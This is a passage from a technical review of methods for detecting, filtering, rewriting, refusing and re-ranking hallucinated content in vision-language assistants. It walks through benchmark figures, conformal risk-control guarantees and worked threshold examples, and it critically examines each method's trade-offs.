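|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.25 | 21.93% | 10.87% | 7.07% | 5.77% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 0.30 | 20.33% | 12.73% | 7.26% | 6.19% |
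| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 0.125 | 21.47% | 12.60% | 7.12% | 5.63% |

EGVCA had the lowest CHAIR_S on every assistant, ahead of seven methods that change how the assistant picks tokens. The best of those seven reached 16.20% on LLaVA-1.5.

The filter removed more than half of the text. LLaVA-1.5 wrote an average of 3.33 sentences per caption, and the user would have received 1.46. The filter shortened 92% of captions, usually starting its cut at the second or third sentence. It removed an average of 1.86 sentences per caption, but only 0.92 of those had failed the threshold, and it removed the rest because they came after one that had failed.

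CHAIR_S fell by 50%, about as much as the number of sentences did, but CHAIR_I fell by only 18%. Most of the improvement in CHAIR_S therefore seems to come from writing fewer sentences, which helps more because later sentences contain more errors.

The threshold controls how much text survives, as the results for LLaVA-1.5 show:

| τ | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cutting | 21.93% | 7.07% | 21.44 |
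| 0 | 20.47% | 6.96% | 21.67 |
| 0.125 | 14.73% | 6.47% | 22.23 |
| 0.25 | 10.87% | 5.77% | 22.19 |
| 0.5 | 7.47% | 4.56% | 21.73 |
| 1.0 | 6.47% | 4.24% | 21.27 |

Han and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.25 from these results, so the headline figure comes from the same runs they used to choose it. The gains level off at high thresholds because the method always keeps the first sentence. Among first sentences that mention an object, 6.67% include one that is not in the image, which is close to the lowest CHAIR_S in the table.

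SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human-written captions of the same photograph. It rose slightly at τ = 0.25, while three measures of word overlap rose much more, including BLEU-4, which went from 7.89 to 14.53. Han and colleagues conclude that the method preserves caption quality. But COCO's human captions are single short sentences, so a long description moves closer to them when it loses its second half. SPICE also combines precision with recall, so a gain in precision can mask a loss of content. The paper doesn't report object recall, which would show how many real objects disappeared with the cut text.

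For a yes/no question there is nothing to cut, so EGVCA adjusts the decision instead. It starts from the assistant's margin, m = log P(Yes) − log P(No), and computes two kinds of evidence. V is the average evidence for the objects, attributes and relations that the question mentions, using the same with-and-without-image comparison. M is the margin with the image minus the margin with the blank. The adjusted margin is:

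m′ = m + λ(½V + ½M − τ)

The answer is "yes" if m′ is above zero. On POPE, the best setting for LLaVA-1.5 was λ = 2 and τ = 1. Suppose someone asks whether the photograph shows a computer mouse, and the assistant's margin for "yes" is 0.3. With the blank the margin is 0.5, so M = −0.2. If V = 0.1, then m′ = 0.3 + 2(0.05 − 0.1 − 1) = −1.8, and the answer changes to "no".

This adjustment raised LLaVA-1.5's average F1 on POPE from 84.11% to 86.48%. But on the adversarial questions, which are most like the one about the mouse, its accuracy fell from 83.47% to 80.97%.

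### Refusing before the answer begins

The system can refuse before the assistant writes anything, and a refusal can't leave a broken sentence. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict from the image and question alone whether the answer would contain a hallucination. The probes use the assistant's internal activations from processing these inputs, which it has to do anyway before writing its first token.

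The researchers compared three places to read the model's internal activations: the vision encoder's averaged output, the hidden state at the last image token, and the hidden state at the last token of the question. The third can draw on the whole image and the whole question. At each place, a small neural network turns the activations into a risk score between 0 and 1.

The training and test data came from 10,000 questions, about two thirds of them yes/no, in six existing benchmarks. Eight open assistants answered every question, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained a hallucination by comparing it with a reference. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a 200-answer sample. The probes were trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest.

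Reading the last question token worked best for seven of the eight assistants, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93. FastVLM-7B was the exception, at 0.61. The signal builds up as the assistant processes its inputs. For Gemma-3-12B, AUROC rose from 0.72 at the first layer tested to 0.93 at the last.

Kogilathota and colleagues then simulated a filter that refuses the riskiest questions. For each assistant they used the threshold with the best F1.

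| Assistant | Hallucinations caught | Refusals that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 80.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 70.8% | 57.2% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 69.2% | 49.8% |
| LLaVA | 68.8% | 53.9% |
| Phi-4-VL | 66.8% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 62.4% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.0% | 48.6% |
| FastVLM-7B | 25.3% | 15.3% |

For models other than FastVLM, the filter caught 57% to 80% of hallucinations, but about half of its refusals replaced good answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many questions it refuses. If 125 of every 1,000 answers contained a hallucination, which is close to Molmo's rate on these questions, the filter would refuse about 185 questions, of which 100 would have produced hallucinations and 85 good answers. Of the 815 answers that reached the user, 25 would still contain hallucinations. The error rate would fall from 12.5% to about 3%, but the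 user would lose roughly one good answer in ten.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers picked each threshold on the same questions they used to measure the result. The test questions also came from the same six benchmarks as the training questions. Tong and colleagues' probe failed when they moved it to a new dataset, and the HALP experiments do not show whether a probe that runs before generation would do better.

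The probe's high AUROC may also come partly from recognizing the type of question. Hallucination rates ranged from about 6% in some categories to 47% for questions about time and video, so a probe could score well overall just by telling categories apart. Within a single category, it often did worse. Averaged over the eight assistants, AUROC was 0.88 for questions about objects, 0.80 for attributes and 0.71 for relations. It was lowest in the two categories where the assistants hallucinated most, at 0.69 for knowledge and identity, such as naming a landmark, and 0.46 for time and video. The score for time and video is no better than guessing, although it is based on only 170 of the 10,000 questions.

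An even earlier check uses only the vision encoder's output, before the language model runs. It caught 29% to 56% of hallucinations, with a precision of only 15% to 41%.

Refusal suits short answers better than descriptions. A probe that runs before generation gives one score for the whole request, so it can't keep a description's correct sentences and block only the false ones. If about half of an assistant's long descriptions contain a false object, as with LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, a filter that refused every risky request would refuse about half of the requests.

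Kogilathota and colleagues also suggest sending risky questions to a stronger model instead of refusing them. A false alarm would then use extra computation, but the user would still get an answer. They did not test how many errors the stronger model would fix.

### Rewriting the flagged part

Of the four responses, only rewriting can replace a false detail with a true one. If the assistant calls a grey cat black, a filter can at best remove the word "black", while rewriting can change it to "grey". But another language model usually does the rewriting, and it can make its own mistakes.

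Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, built an early version of such a pipeline. It needs no training and sees only the image and the finished answer, so it works with any assistant. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes its five stages, which would handle the example like this:

1. Key concept extraction lists the main objects in the answer: cat, chair, laptop, table, mouse and cup.
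2. Question formulation writes questions about them, such as "Is there a computer mouse?" and "What color is the cat?"
3. Visual knowledge validation answers the questions with specialist models.
4. Visual claim generation turns the questions and answers into statements about the image, such as "There is no computer mouse."
5. Hallucination correction rewrites the answer to agree with those statements and adds the evidence for the changes.

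An operator can inspect each stage's output to see why a sentence changed. In the original POPE tests, accuracy improved by 30.66% for MiniGPT-4 and 24.33% for mPLUG-Owl, two early assistants.

Later researchers who used Woodpecker as a baseline got mixed results. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran it on three assistants in *ONLY*, and *Generate, but Verify* reports tests on two.

| Study | Measure | Assistant | Original answers | After Woodpecker |
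|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Generate, but Verify* | CHAIR_S on COCO (lower is better) | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| *Generate, but Verify* | CHAIR_S on COCO | LLaVA-MORE | 52.0% | 51.0% |
| Wan and colleagues | CHAIR_S on COCO, up to 128 tokens | LLaVA-1.5 | 55.0% | 57.6% |
| Wan and colleagues | CHAIR_S on COCO, up to 128 tokens | InstructBLIP | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Wan and colleagues | CHAIR_S on COCO, up to 128 tokens | Qwen-VL | 52.0% | 51.8% |
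| *Generate, but Verify* | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, open questions (lower is better) | LLaVA-1.5 | 54% | 58% |
| Wan and colleagues | MME score for existence, count, position and color (higher is better) | LLaVA-1.5 | 562.5 | 588.3 |

Woodpecker lowered CHAIR_S in one study and raised it in the other, though both applied it to the same assistant. Wan and colleagues sampled tokens from the assistant's probabilities, whereas the other study always took the most probable token. Both teams were testing Woodpecker as a rival to their own method, so neither had much reason to tune it.

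Woodpecker did better on narrow questions than on long descriptions. On MME, most of the gain came from questions about whether an object exists and where it is, and the color score didn't change. For a long description, the pipeline has to extract, check and write up many objects correctly instead of checking one fact. *Generate, but Verify* attributes the weak results to errors that carry over from stage to stage, and argues that a single round of rewriting often can't fix a poor first draft.

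Part of the difference may come from how CHAIR counts objects. If a rewritten answer says "there is no computer mouse", CHAIR can still count the mouse as a hallucinated object, as Hsu and colleagues found with other denials. Neither study reports how often this happened.

Rewriting also removed some correct content. In *Generate, but Verify*, object recall on AMBER (Cover) fell from 51.0% to 48.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 53.1% to 50.7% for LLaVA-MORE. The share of LLaVA-MORE's AMBER answers with a hallucination did not fall in return (36.6% before, 36.7% after).

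Newer systems try to limit the damage by changing less text. In ZINA, built by Wada and colleagues, one model lists the wrong words and labels each error as one of six types: object, attribute, number, text, relation or fact. An ordinary program then marks those words in the answer, and a second model checks each mark in context and suggests a replacement. Because the program copies everything else exactly, the models can't alter correct text by accident. GPT-4o, which had to reproduce the whole answer while editing it, changed "ticket vending machine" to "ticket machine" in one example.

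Wada and colleagues tested ZINA on descriptions from twelve models, in which human annotators had marked the errors. ZINA found the wrong words and their error types with an F1 of 45.15%, against 29.37% for GPT-4o. A single model trained to find and tag the errors in one step scored only 21.91%, so splitting the work made a large difference. An F1 of 45% means that many errors go unmarked or many marks are wrong, and Wada and colleagues say that ZINA often marks too few errors.

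The test also made the task easier than it would be in deployment, because every system received a detailed human-written description of the picture along with the image. GPT-4o scored 27.02% without seeing the image, so it was mostly comparing two texts. An operator screening a live answer has no such description, and the results don't show how well ZINA would work from the image alone.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, decide how much to rewrite according to what is wrong. They work with questions about satellite and aerial images, where the assistant writes out its reasoning and then a short answer. They warn that rewriting everything can spoil a correct answer that came with faulty reasoning. Their system, FaithRS, therefore uses a detector and a gate with three routes:

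- If the detector finds no hallucination, the response stays as it is.
- If it finds one and the answer is wrong, the assistant rewrites both the reasoning and the answer.
- If it finds one but the answer is right, the assistant rewrites only the reasoning.

The detector gives the assistant the type of error, its likely cause and the relevant visual evidence, rather than only a flag. Its precision and detection rate were both about 90%. Late in training, roughly 60% of rewrites by the smallest FaithRS model corrected a wrong answer, and only 1% to 3% made an answer worse.

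Those numbers come from training, when the detector and the gate had access to the correct answer. A deployed gate would not know whether the answer was right, so it could not choose between the second and third routes in the same way. Training also rewarded the assistant for passing the detector's checks, so it may partly have learned to write text that the detector doesn't flag.

FaithRS changes the assistant's weights, so its benchmark scores measure the training as well as the rewriting. The 9B model's average over four remote-sensing benchmarks rose from 68.94 to 72.23, but its score on one of them, MME-RealWorld-RS, fell from 62.09 to 57.51. Liu and colleagues suggest that more cautious, evidence-based answers may score worse on some question formats.

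## Choosing the threshold: false alarms and statistical guarantees

Kogilathota and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 for refusing risky questions, and about half of the refusals replaced good answers. F1 doesn't account for how much a miss or a false alarm harms the user. An operator can instead set the threshold by weighing those harms or by limiting the share of errors in the text that gets through. Either way, the right threshold depends on how often the assistant is wrong.

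### The price of catching one error

The table compares an assistant with a 10% base rate of hallucinations and a better one with a 2% base rate. Each makes 1,000 claims, and the detector catches 80% of hallucinations and flags 10% of correct claims.

| Per 1,000 claims | 10% base rate | 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 100 | 20 |
| Hallucinations flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Correct claims flagged | 90 | 98 |
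| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 47% | 14% |
| Claims let through | 830 | 886 |
| Hallucinations among them | 20 (2.4%) | 4 (0.45%) |
| Correct claims lost per hallucination removed | 1.1 | 6.1 |

With the better assistant, the filter removes a fifth as many hallucinations and slightly more correct claims. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, the price of each hallucination removed is:

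Correct claims lost per hallucination removed = f(1 − b) / (d·b)

The same filter therefore raises more false alarms per hallucination caught as assistants improve. To bring that ratio back down to 1.1 at a 2% base rate, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.8% while still catching 80% of hallucinations.

False alarms also add up over an answer. If the filter wrongly removes each correct claim with an independent probability of 10%, it removes at least one claim from 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of correct five-claim answers. For ten-claim answers, the figure is 65%. In practice, false alarms may cluster, for example in dark photographs. Fewer answers would then lose claims, but the affected answers would lose more, and the average loss would still be half a claim per five-claim answer.

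### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose a claim has probability p of being a hallucination. Showing it costs C_miss if it is false, so the expected cost is p·C_miss. Withholding it costs C_alarm if it is true, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·C_alarm. The filter should flag the claim when showing it costs more:

p·C_miss > (1 − p)·C_alarm

which rearranges to

p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

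The best threshold depends only on how bad a miss (showing a false claim) is relative to a false alarm (withholding a true one). Suppose a blind user photographs a medicine bottle and asks for the dose. The user can't check the answer, and a wrong dose could do serious harm, while a withheld answer might mean taking another photograph or calling a pharmacist. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should withhold any claim with more than a 1% chance of being false. In a casual caption for a holiday photograph, a wrong detail and a missing detail might be equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%.

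These thresholds lead to different uses of the detector in the table. For the casual caption, the filter should delete nothing at either base rate, because even a flagged claim is more likely to be true than false. For the medicine bottle, an unflagged claim from the weaker assistant has a 2.4% chance of being false. This exceeds the 1% limit, so the system should withhold every answer until it has a better detector or assistant. With the better assistant, unflagged claims have a 0.45% chance of being false and can go through.

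Even within one answer, a wrong dose matters more than a wrong cap color, so using one threshold for both is a compromise. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does in response. Silently deleting a correct warning about alcohol could be dangerous, whereas after a refusal the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

The rule requires p to be a real probability, but most detector scores are not. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) computed P(True), a score from the assistant's yes/no judgement of its own text, for LLaVA-1.5's claims about COCO photographs. False claims still averaged 0.66. If an operator treated that score as the probability that a claim is true, a typical false claim would seem to have only a 34% chance of being false, and the caption filter would keep it.

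Using labelled examples to rescale scores can correct this. But *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) cites tests on medical image questions in which such rescaling made confidence more accurate but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Risk-retention curves

An operator who can't quantify the harm from each kind of error can still choose from the available trade-offs. A risk-retention curve, which most papers call a risk-coverage curve, shows the error rate among retained claims at each retention rate. A good detector keeps this error rate low even when it retains most claims.

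*Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws such a curve for LLaVA-1.5 on 1,440 claims that an object is present in a COCO photograph, half of them false. Its detector works much like the evidence score of Han and colleagues, with a black image as the blank input. The filter could let through only 18% of the claims if the error rate had to stay at or below 5%, and 40% if the limit was 20%.

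The even split between true and false claims makes these numbers look worse than they would in ordinary use. Even a perfect detector would have to withhold 47% of the claims to reach a 5% error rate. If m is the share of hallucinations let through and k the share of correct claims let through, the error rate after filtering is:

Risk = b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)·k)

The detector in the 1,000-claim example has m = 0.2 and k = 0.9. After filtering, 18% of the remaining claims are false if half the original claims were false, but 2.4% are false if a tenth were. A retention rate measured on a balanced test therefore doesn't carry over to an assistant's normal answers.

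Some detectors can't reach a low error rate at any useful retention rate, even if their AUROC is good. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this in text-only models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.844 on Qwen3-4B, but it gave many answers, both correct and hallucinated, a score of zero, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. When Ministral-8B answered biomedical questions, the entropy-based detectors could not bring the error rate below 15% without withholding nearly everything. Adding a probe trained on labelled answers reduced the lowest error rate they could reach.

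### From a target to a guarantee

Suppose the operator wants at most 10% of the claims that pass the filter to be false. Choosing the threshold that meets this target on a sample of labelled claims doesn't guarantee the same error rate on new claims, because the threshold that looks best on the sample probably does so partly by chance. Xu and colleagues tried a method of this kind on 300 random splits of their data, and the error rate on the held-out claims exceeded the target in about half of the splits.

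Conformal risk control adds a safety margin for luck. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, a higher score means better support from the image, and a claim survives if its score reaches the threshold. The steps are:

1. Collect calibration data. The assistant describes images like those it will meet in use, and people or a strong model label the claims as true or false. Xu and colleagues keep one claim per image, because claims about the same image are not independent.
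2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the scores. Xu and colleagues use 17.
3. For each threshold, count the surviving claims and the false ones among them, and compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. If 10 of 200 surviving claims are false, the observed rate is 5%, and the 90% upper bound is 7.6%.
4. Widen the bounds to allow for the number of thresholds, since each one is another chance to be lucky. With 17 thresholds, the bound in this example rises to 10.3%.
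5. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If none qualifies, withhold everything.

At a 10% target, the threshold in the example narrowly fails, although only 5% of its surviving calibration claims were false.

With at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration data, the filter's true error rate, averaged over future claims from the same source, is at or below the target. This guarantee holds no matter how poor the detector is, because a poor detector leads to a stricter threshold, which removes more text.

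A filter can meet its average error target and still work badly for one group of users. If 90% of requests are about everyday photographs, with a 5% error rate after filtering, and 10% are about medicine labels, with a 55% error rate, the overall rate is exactly 10%. An operator with a 10% target would meet it even though more than half of the surviving claims about medicine labels were wrong. Calibrating separately for medicine labels would fix this, but requires enough labelled examples.

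The calibration data must also resemble the deployed data. A new version of the assistant, a different prompt or a different way of splitting answers into claims can invalidate the threshold. In text-only tests, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*) found that calibrating on another model's claims could leave the share of fully correct outputs below the target.

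The safety margin can be large. Atabuzzaman and colleagues use a different bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which adds the following margin to the observed error rate over n calibration answers:

Margin = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With n = 400 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 5.4 percentage points. But the method can choose from up to 20,000 thresholds, and allowing for all of them raises the margin to 12.4 points. The researchers' thresholds, chosen for a 10% target, therefore guarantee only 17%. A true 10% guarantee is impossible with this method and 400 answers, because the margin alone exceeds 10 points. With a fixed list of 17 thresholds, the margin would be 8.0 points.

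### Guaranteeing whole answers

A user may care more about whether an answer contains any error than about the average error rate of its claims. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents ConfLVLM, a filter designed to address the first concern. It deletes claims that score at or below a threshold, and a language model merges the rest.

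ConfLVLM calibrates its threshold on whole answers. If an answer's claims about the cat, the laptop, the cup and the invented mouse score 0.31, 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22, the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim is 0.22, the mouse's score. ConfLVLM finds this cutoff for each of 400 labelled answers, sorts the cutoffs in ascending order, and uses the 361st as its threshold. If a new answer comes from the same source, its cutoff is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordering. The filter removes all the new answer's false claims if that cutoff is at or below the threshold, which has a probability of at least 361/401, or 90%.

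Li and colleagues tested ConfLVLM on 500 COCO photographs, with 400 for calibration and 100 for testing in each of 50 random splits. GPT-4o labelled the claims, and CLIP similarity was the detector score. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the reported detection rates and F1 scores.

| Assistant | Answers with an error, before | Answers with an error, after | Hallucinations removed | Share of all claims removed | Precision |
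|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% | 10.2% | 95.3% | about 90% | 34% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.0% | 9.4% | 94.5% | about 90% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 79.3% | 10.5% | 93.6% | about 90% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% | 9.7% | 85.0% | about 85% | 5% |

The filter came within about half a percentage point of its 10% target on every assistant, but it removed nearly every claim to do so. Deleting 90% of claims at random would also remove about 90% of the hallucinations, so the CLIP score added little. Li and colleagues compare ConfLVLM with a baseline that randomly deletes only 10% of claims, which makes the detector look much better than it is. Atabuzzaman and colleagues measured CLIP's AUROC on the three open assistants' claims at 0.63, 0.52 and 0.52, the last two barely above chance.

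The precision column shows the base-rate effect. About a third of LLaVA-1.5's claims were false, compared with about 5% of GPT-4o-mini's. Roughly 19 of every 20 GPT-4o-mini claims that the filter removed were correct.

Removing every claim also satisfies the guarantee, because ConfLVLM counts an empty answer as free of errors. Atabuzzaman and colleagues report that ConfLVLM left 57% of LLaVA-1.5's answers empty. The 10.2% of answers that still contained errors must all be among the other 43%, so about one in four non-empty answers contained an error (10.2 / 43 = 24%).

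Chen and colleagues suggest reporting the share of outputs that are not empty, and the share of those that are fully correct. They also check whether outputs that had enough correct information to answer the question before filtering still do afterwards. In their text-only tests, strict targets often left outputs with little useful content.

ConfLVLM also lets the operator tolerate small errors. Each invented object counts as 3 points, and each error of another kind, such as a wrong color or position, counts as 1. With a tolerance of 2 points, the filter is meant to keep at least 90% of answers within that limit, which allows two small errors but no invented object. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the share of claims removed from about 85% to roughly half, but raised the share of answers with any error from 9.7% to 28.5%. This is a crude form of the cost rule, with weights chosen by hand.

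The choice of detector matters more for specialized images. On chest X-rays, scores from a version of CLIP trained on biomedical data removed fewer claims than scores from the assistant's own probabilities, with the same guarantee. On scanned invoices, a small model built for documents kept about 10% more content than the assistants' own scores at a 40% error target.

The guarantee applies to the list of surviving claims, but the user reads a text that a language model has merged from them. ConfLVLM prompts the model to reuse the original words and add no claims, but nothing enforces this. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that repairing filtered text with a language model can reintroduce fabricated claims.

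The guarantee also doesn't prevent dangling references. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, address the same problem in mathematical solutions by mapping how the steps depend on each other and keeping a step only if the steps it relies on are kept too. They reached 90% correctness under this stricter definition while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. A similar map for image descriptions could remove "It is black and has a cable" when the claim about the mouse is removed.

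### A better score keeps more text

IntroConformal scores each claim with the assistant's own P(True) instead of CLIP. On LLaVA-1.5's claims about COCO photographs, this raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.82.

The table shows what the better score achieved on 100 test photographs. An answer counts as empty if the filter removed all its claims.

| Assistant | Empty answers with CLIP | Empty answers with self-check | Hallucinations removed by self-check | Precision of self-check |
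|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57% | 25% | 97.4% | 41% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 65% | 23% | 95.1% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 51% | 13% | 94.0% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 0% | 85.2% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30% | 0% | 79.4% | 12% |

The self-check left far fewer answers empty, but the remaining answers were still short. It removed about three quarters of LLaVA-1.5's claims, while CLIP removed about nine tenths. It left none of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers empty, but 88% of the claims it removed from them were correct.

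IntroConformal limits the average share of false claims per answer, while ConfLVLM limits the share of answers that contain any false claim, so a 5% result under IntroConformal is not directly comparable with a 10% result under ConfLVLM. Both methods count an empty answer as free of false claims.

Both guarantees also depend on the labels. IntroConformal used GPT-5.4 to label claims about bird, car and dog photographs and about invoices, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the labels in a sample of 372. A guarantee based on such labels limits the rate of disagreement with GPT-5.4, which may differ from the true error rate.

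Atabuzzaman and colleagues randomly flipped some of the calibration labels for LLaVA-1.5 to test the effect of labelling mistakes. With 5% flipped, the share of empty answers rose from 25% to 54%, and with 15% flipped it reached 77%. The error rate fell because the mistakes made the assistant appear less accurate, which led to a stricter threshold. Systematic mistakes could instead make the threshold too lenient. If the labelling model shared the assistant's tendency to report a mouse beside every laptop, calibration would count those claims as correct.

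### Looking again before withholding

If a claim's score is borderline, Xu and colleagues' system scores it again on five zoomed-in crops of the image and keeps the highest score. A small object, such as a kite, may be barely visible in the full photograph but obvious in a crop.

Taking the highest of several scores breaks the guarantee if the threshold stays the same. It can raise a claim's score but never lower it, so more hallucinations pass. When Xu and colleagues kept the old threshold with a 10% error target, the filter let through 60% of claims, but its error rate exceeded the target in all 300 splits.

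The solution is to put the calibration claims through the same procedure, including the crops, and choose the threshold from the resulting scores. The rule for which claims count as borderline can depend on the calibration data only if the correction for multiple attempts covers every rule considered. Xu and colleagues tested seven such rules with 17 thresholds each and corrected for all 119 combinations.

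The table shows the share of claims that LLaVA-1.5 could make under the guarantee. The supplied claims were statements that an object was present in a photograph. The others came from LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions, one object per image, and 20.6% of them were false.

| Target error rate | Supplied claims, one look | Supplied claims, second look | Own claims, one look | Own claims, second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
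| 5% | 14% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% | 24% | 34% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% | 75% | 74% |

Taking a second look helped at a 10% target but required about two extra model runs per supplied claim. At a 5% target, it lowered retention on the supplied claims, because correcting for 119 combinations requires a larger adjustment than correcting for 17 thresholds. For LLaVA-1.5's own claims, no threshold could guarantee the 5% target, so the filter withheld everything. At 20%, the second look made no real difference, because the unfiltered claims almost met the target.

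These results used 3,000 supplied claims and 1,563 of the assistant's own, half for calibration and half for testing. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test on four assistants with only about 500 claims each, the filter could let through at most 4% of claims at a 10% target. Raising the confidence in the guarantee from 90% to 99% had a smaller effect, lowering retention at a 10% target from 23% to 19% in a version that used CLIP to choose the crops.

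Crops do not help with every kind of claim. For "the cup is to the left of the laptop", both objects are in the picture whether or not the claim is true, and comparing the photograph with a black image gave an AUROC of only 0.57. Xu and colleagues raised this to 0.77 by comparing the photograph with its mirror image, in which a true "left" becomes false. Turning the image upside down to check "above" and "below" gave 0.50, probably because upside-down photographs are too unlike the assistant's training images.

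The black-image score was near chance for counts, colors and relative sizes, and no alteration the researchers tried helped. The filter therefore withholds all such claims. The test on LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions checked only whether objects were present, so its 34% retention rate does not indicate how much of a full description the filter would keep.

### Learning when to abstain

An operator could also let an algorithm learn the thresholds. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) does this for multiple-choice questions. Its system has two thresholds on the model's uncertainty. It gives a single answer when uncertainty is below the lower threshold, offers a set of possible answers when it is between the two, and tends to abstain when it is above the upper one. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and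 reward, sets the thresholds to balance accuracy against the size of the answer sets and the frequency of abstention.

For LLaVA-1.6-34B, average accuracy over five image datasets was 86.6%, compared with 84.1% for a standard method with a fixed threshold. AUROC for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.74 to 0.80, but the answer sets also grew, from an average of 1.38 options to 1.86.

The guarantee is weaker than in the other methods because the algorithm computed its reward on the test questions, so it could adapt to the data that the researchers used to evaluate it. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies may overfit and distort the guarantee. A separate set of questions for the final calibration would avoid this problem. Their measure of success also gives credit for abstaining instead of guessing wrongly, so the system can raise its score by answering fewer questions.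 Multiple-choice questions also have a short list of possible answers, unlike open-ended descriptions.

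## Re-ranking several complete answers

A re-ranker picks one of several complete answers without deleting any text, so no sentence is left referring to an object whose earlier mention was removed. Generating the extra answers takes more computing time, and the user can't get anything better than the best answer in the batch.

### Best-of-N step by step

1. The assistant writes N answers to the same image and request. It picks each token at random according to its probability, so the answers differ.
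2. The detector gives each answer a score.
3. The system returns the answer with the best score and discards the rest.

Re-ranking has no threshold, so it returns an answer even when all N are bad. An operator who also wants refusals can apply a threshold to the top-ranked answer's score.

Most detectors score sentences or claims, so the second step needs a rule for combining the scores. Gunjal and colleagues average over the n sentences of a description:

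S = −(1/n) Σ log P(sentence i contains no hallucination)

A lower S is better, and a description with no suspected hallucinations scores 0. Suppose the detector gives the sentences about the cat, the laptop, the mouse and the cup probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.90. Then S = (0.05 + 0.11 + 1.20 + 0.11) / 4 = 0.37. A second candidate with the same sentences except the one about the mouse scores 0.09, so it ranks higher.

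### The first tests with a trained detector

Re-ranking image descriptions with a trained hallucination detector dates back to 2023, when Gunjal and colleagues built the M-HalDetect dataset. InstructBLIP generated 16,000 descriptions, four for each of 4,000 COCO photographs. Ten annotators marked each part of a description as accurate, inaccurate, "analysis" or unsure. "Analysis" meant subjective commentary, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life.

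The researchers built the detector by replacing InstructBLIP's final layer with a classifier. It reads the image and the whole description in one pass and outputs a label at the end of each sentence. A sentence counts as inaccurate if any part of it is inaccurate or unsure. On held-out descriptions, a version with two classes (accurate and inaccurate) labelled 79.2% of sentences correctly. A version with a third class for analysis reached 71.4%, but did about as well as the first when the researchers merged analysis into the accurate class.

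They used the three-class version for re-ranking because the two-class version gave very high scores to commentary. They attribute those scores to harmless commentary being easier to recognize than a correct factual statement. The averaging rule makes this worse. If the description with the mouse gained four sentences of commentary scored at 0.99 each, its S would fall from 0.37 to 0.19. It would then rank above a description with four true but harder-to-check sentences scored at 0.80 each, whose S is 0.22.

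People then rated descriptions of 50 new COCO photographs. The table shows the share of words that were truthful, leaving out commentary.

| Assistant | One answer | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| LLaVA | 0.805 | 0.834 | not tested |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.476 | 0.707 | not tested |

For InstructBLIP, the untruthful share fell from 0.29 to 0.13, a reduction of 55%. For mPLUG-Owl, it fell from 0.524 to 0.293, a reduction of 44%, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 57%. For LLaVA, it fell by 15%, but a change of three percentage points on 50 photographs could be partly due to chance. The detector was trained only on InstructBLIP's descriptions, so the large reduction for mPLUG-Owl suggests that the detector can also find other assistants' errors.

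Choosing the best of 16 candidates raised InstructBLIP's score by 11 points, and choosing from 64 added only 5 more. The description the detector ranked lowest of the 64 averaged 0.53, so the assistant's answers to the same request vary widely in accuracy. The single answers in the table came from always taking the most probable token, while the candidates came from random sampling. InstructBLIP fine-tuned on the same labels scored 0.83, about the same as best-of-16, without generating extra answers at deployment.

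Gunjal and colleagues also noticed that some descriptions had become slightly more generic. Their measure can't show how much this matters, because a vague but accurate description scores as well as a detailed one.

A bias towards short answers is another risk. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, first trained an assistant on pairs of its own answers, making the more accurate one in each pair more likely. They then used the trained assistant as its own detector. Its score for an answer of T tokens compares the probability of each token after and before training:

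r = (β/T) Σ log (P_after / P_before)

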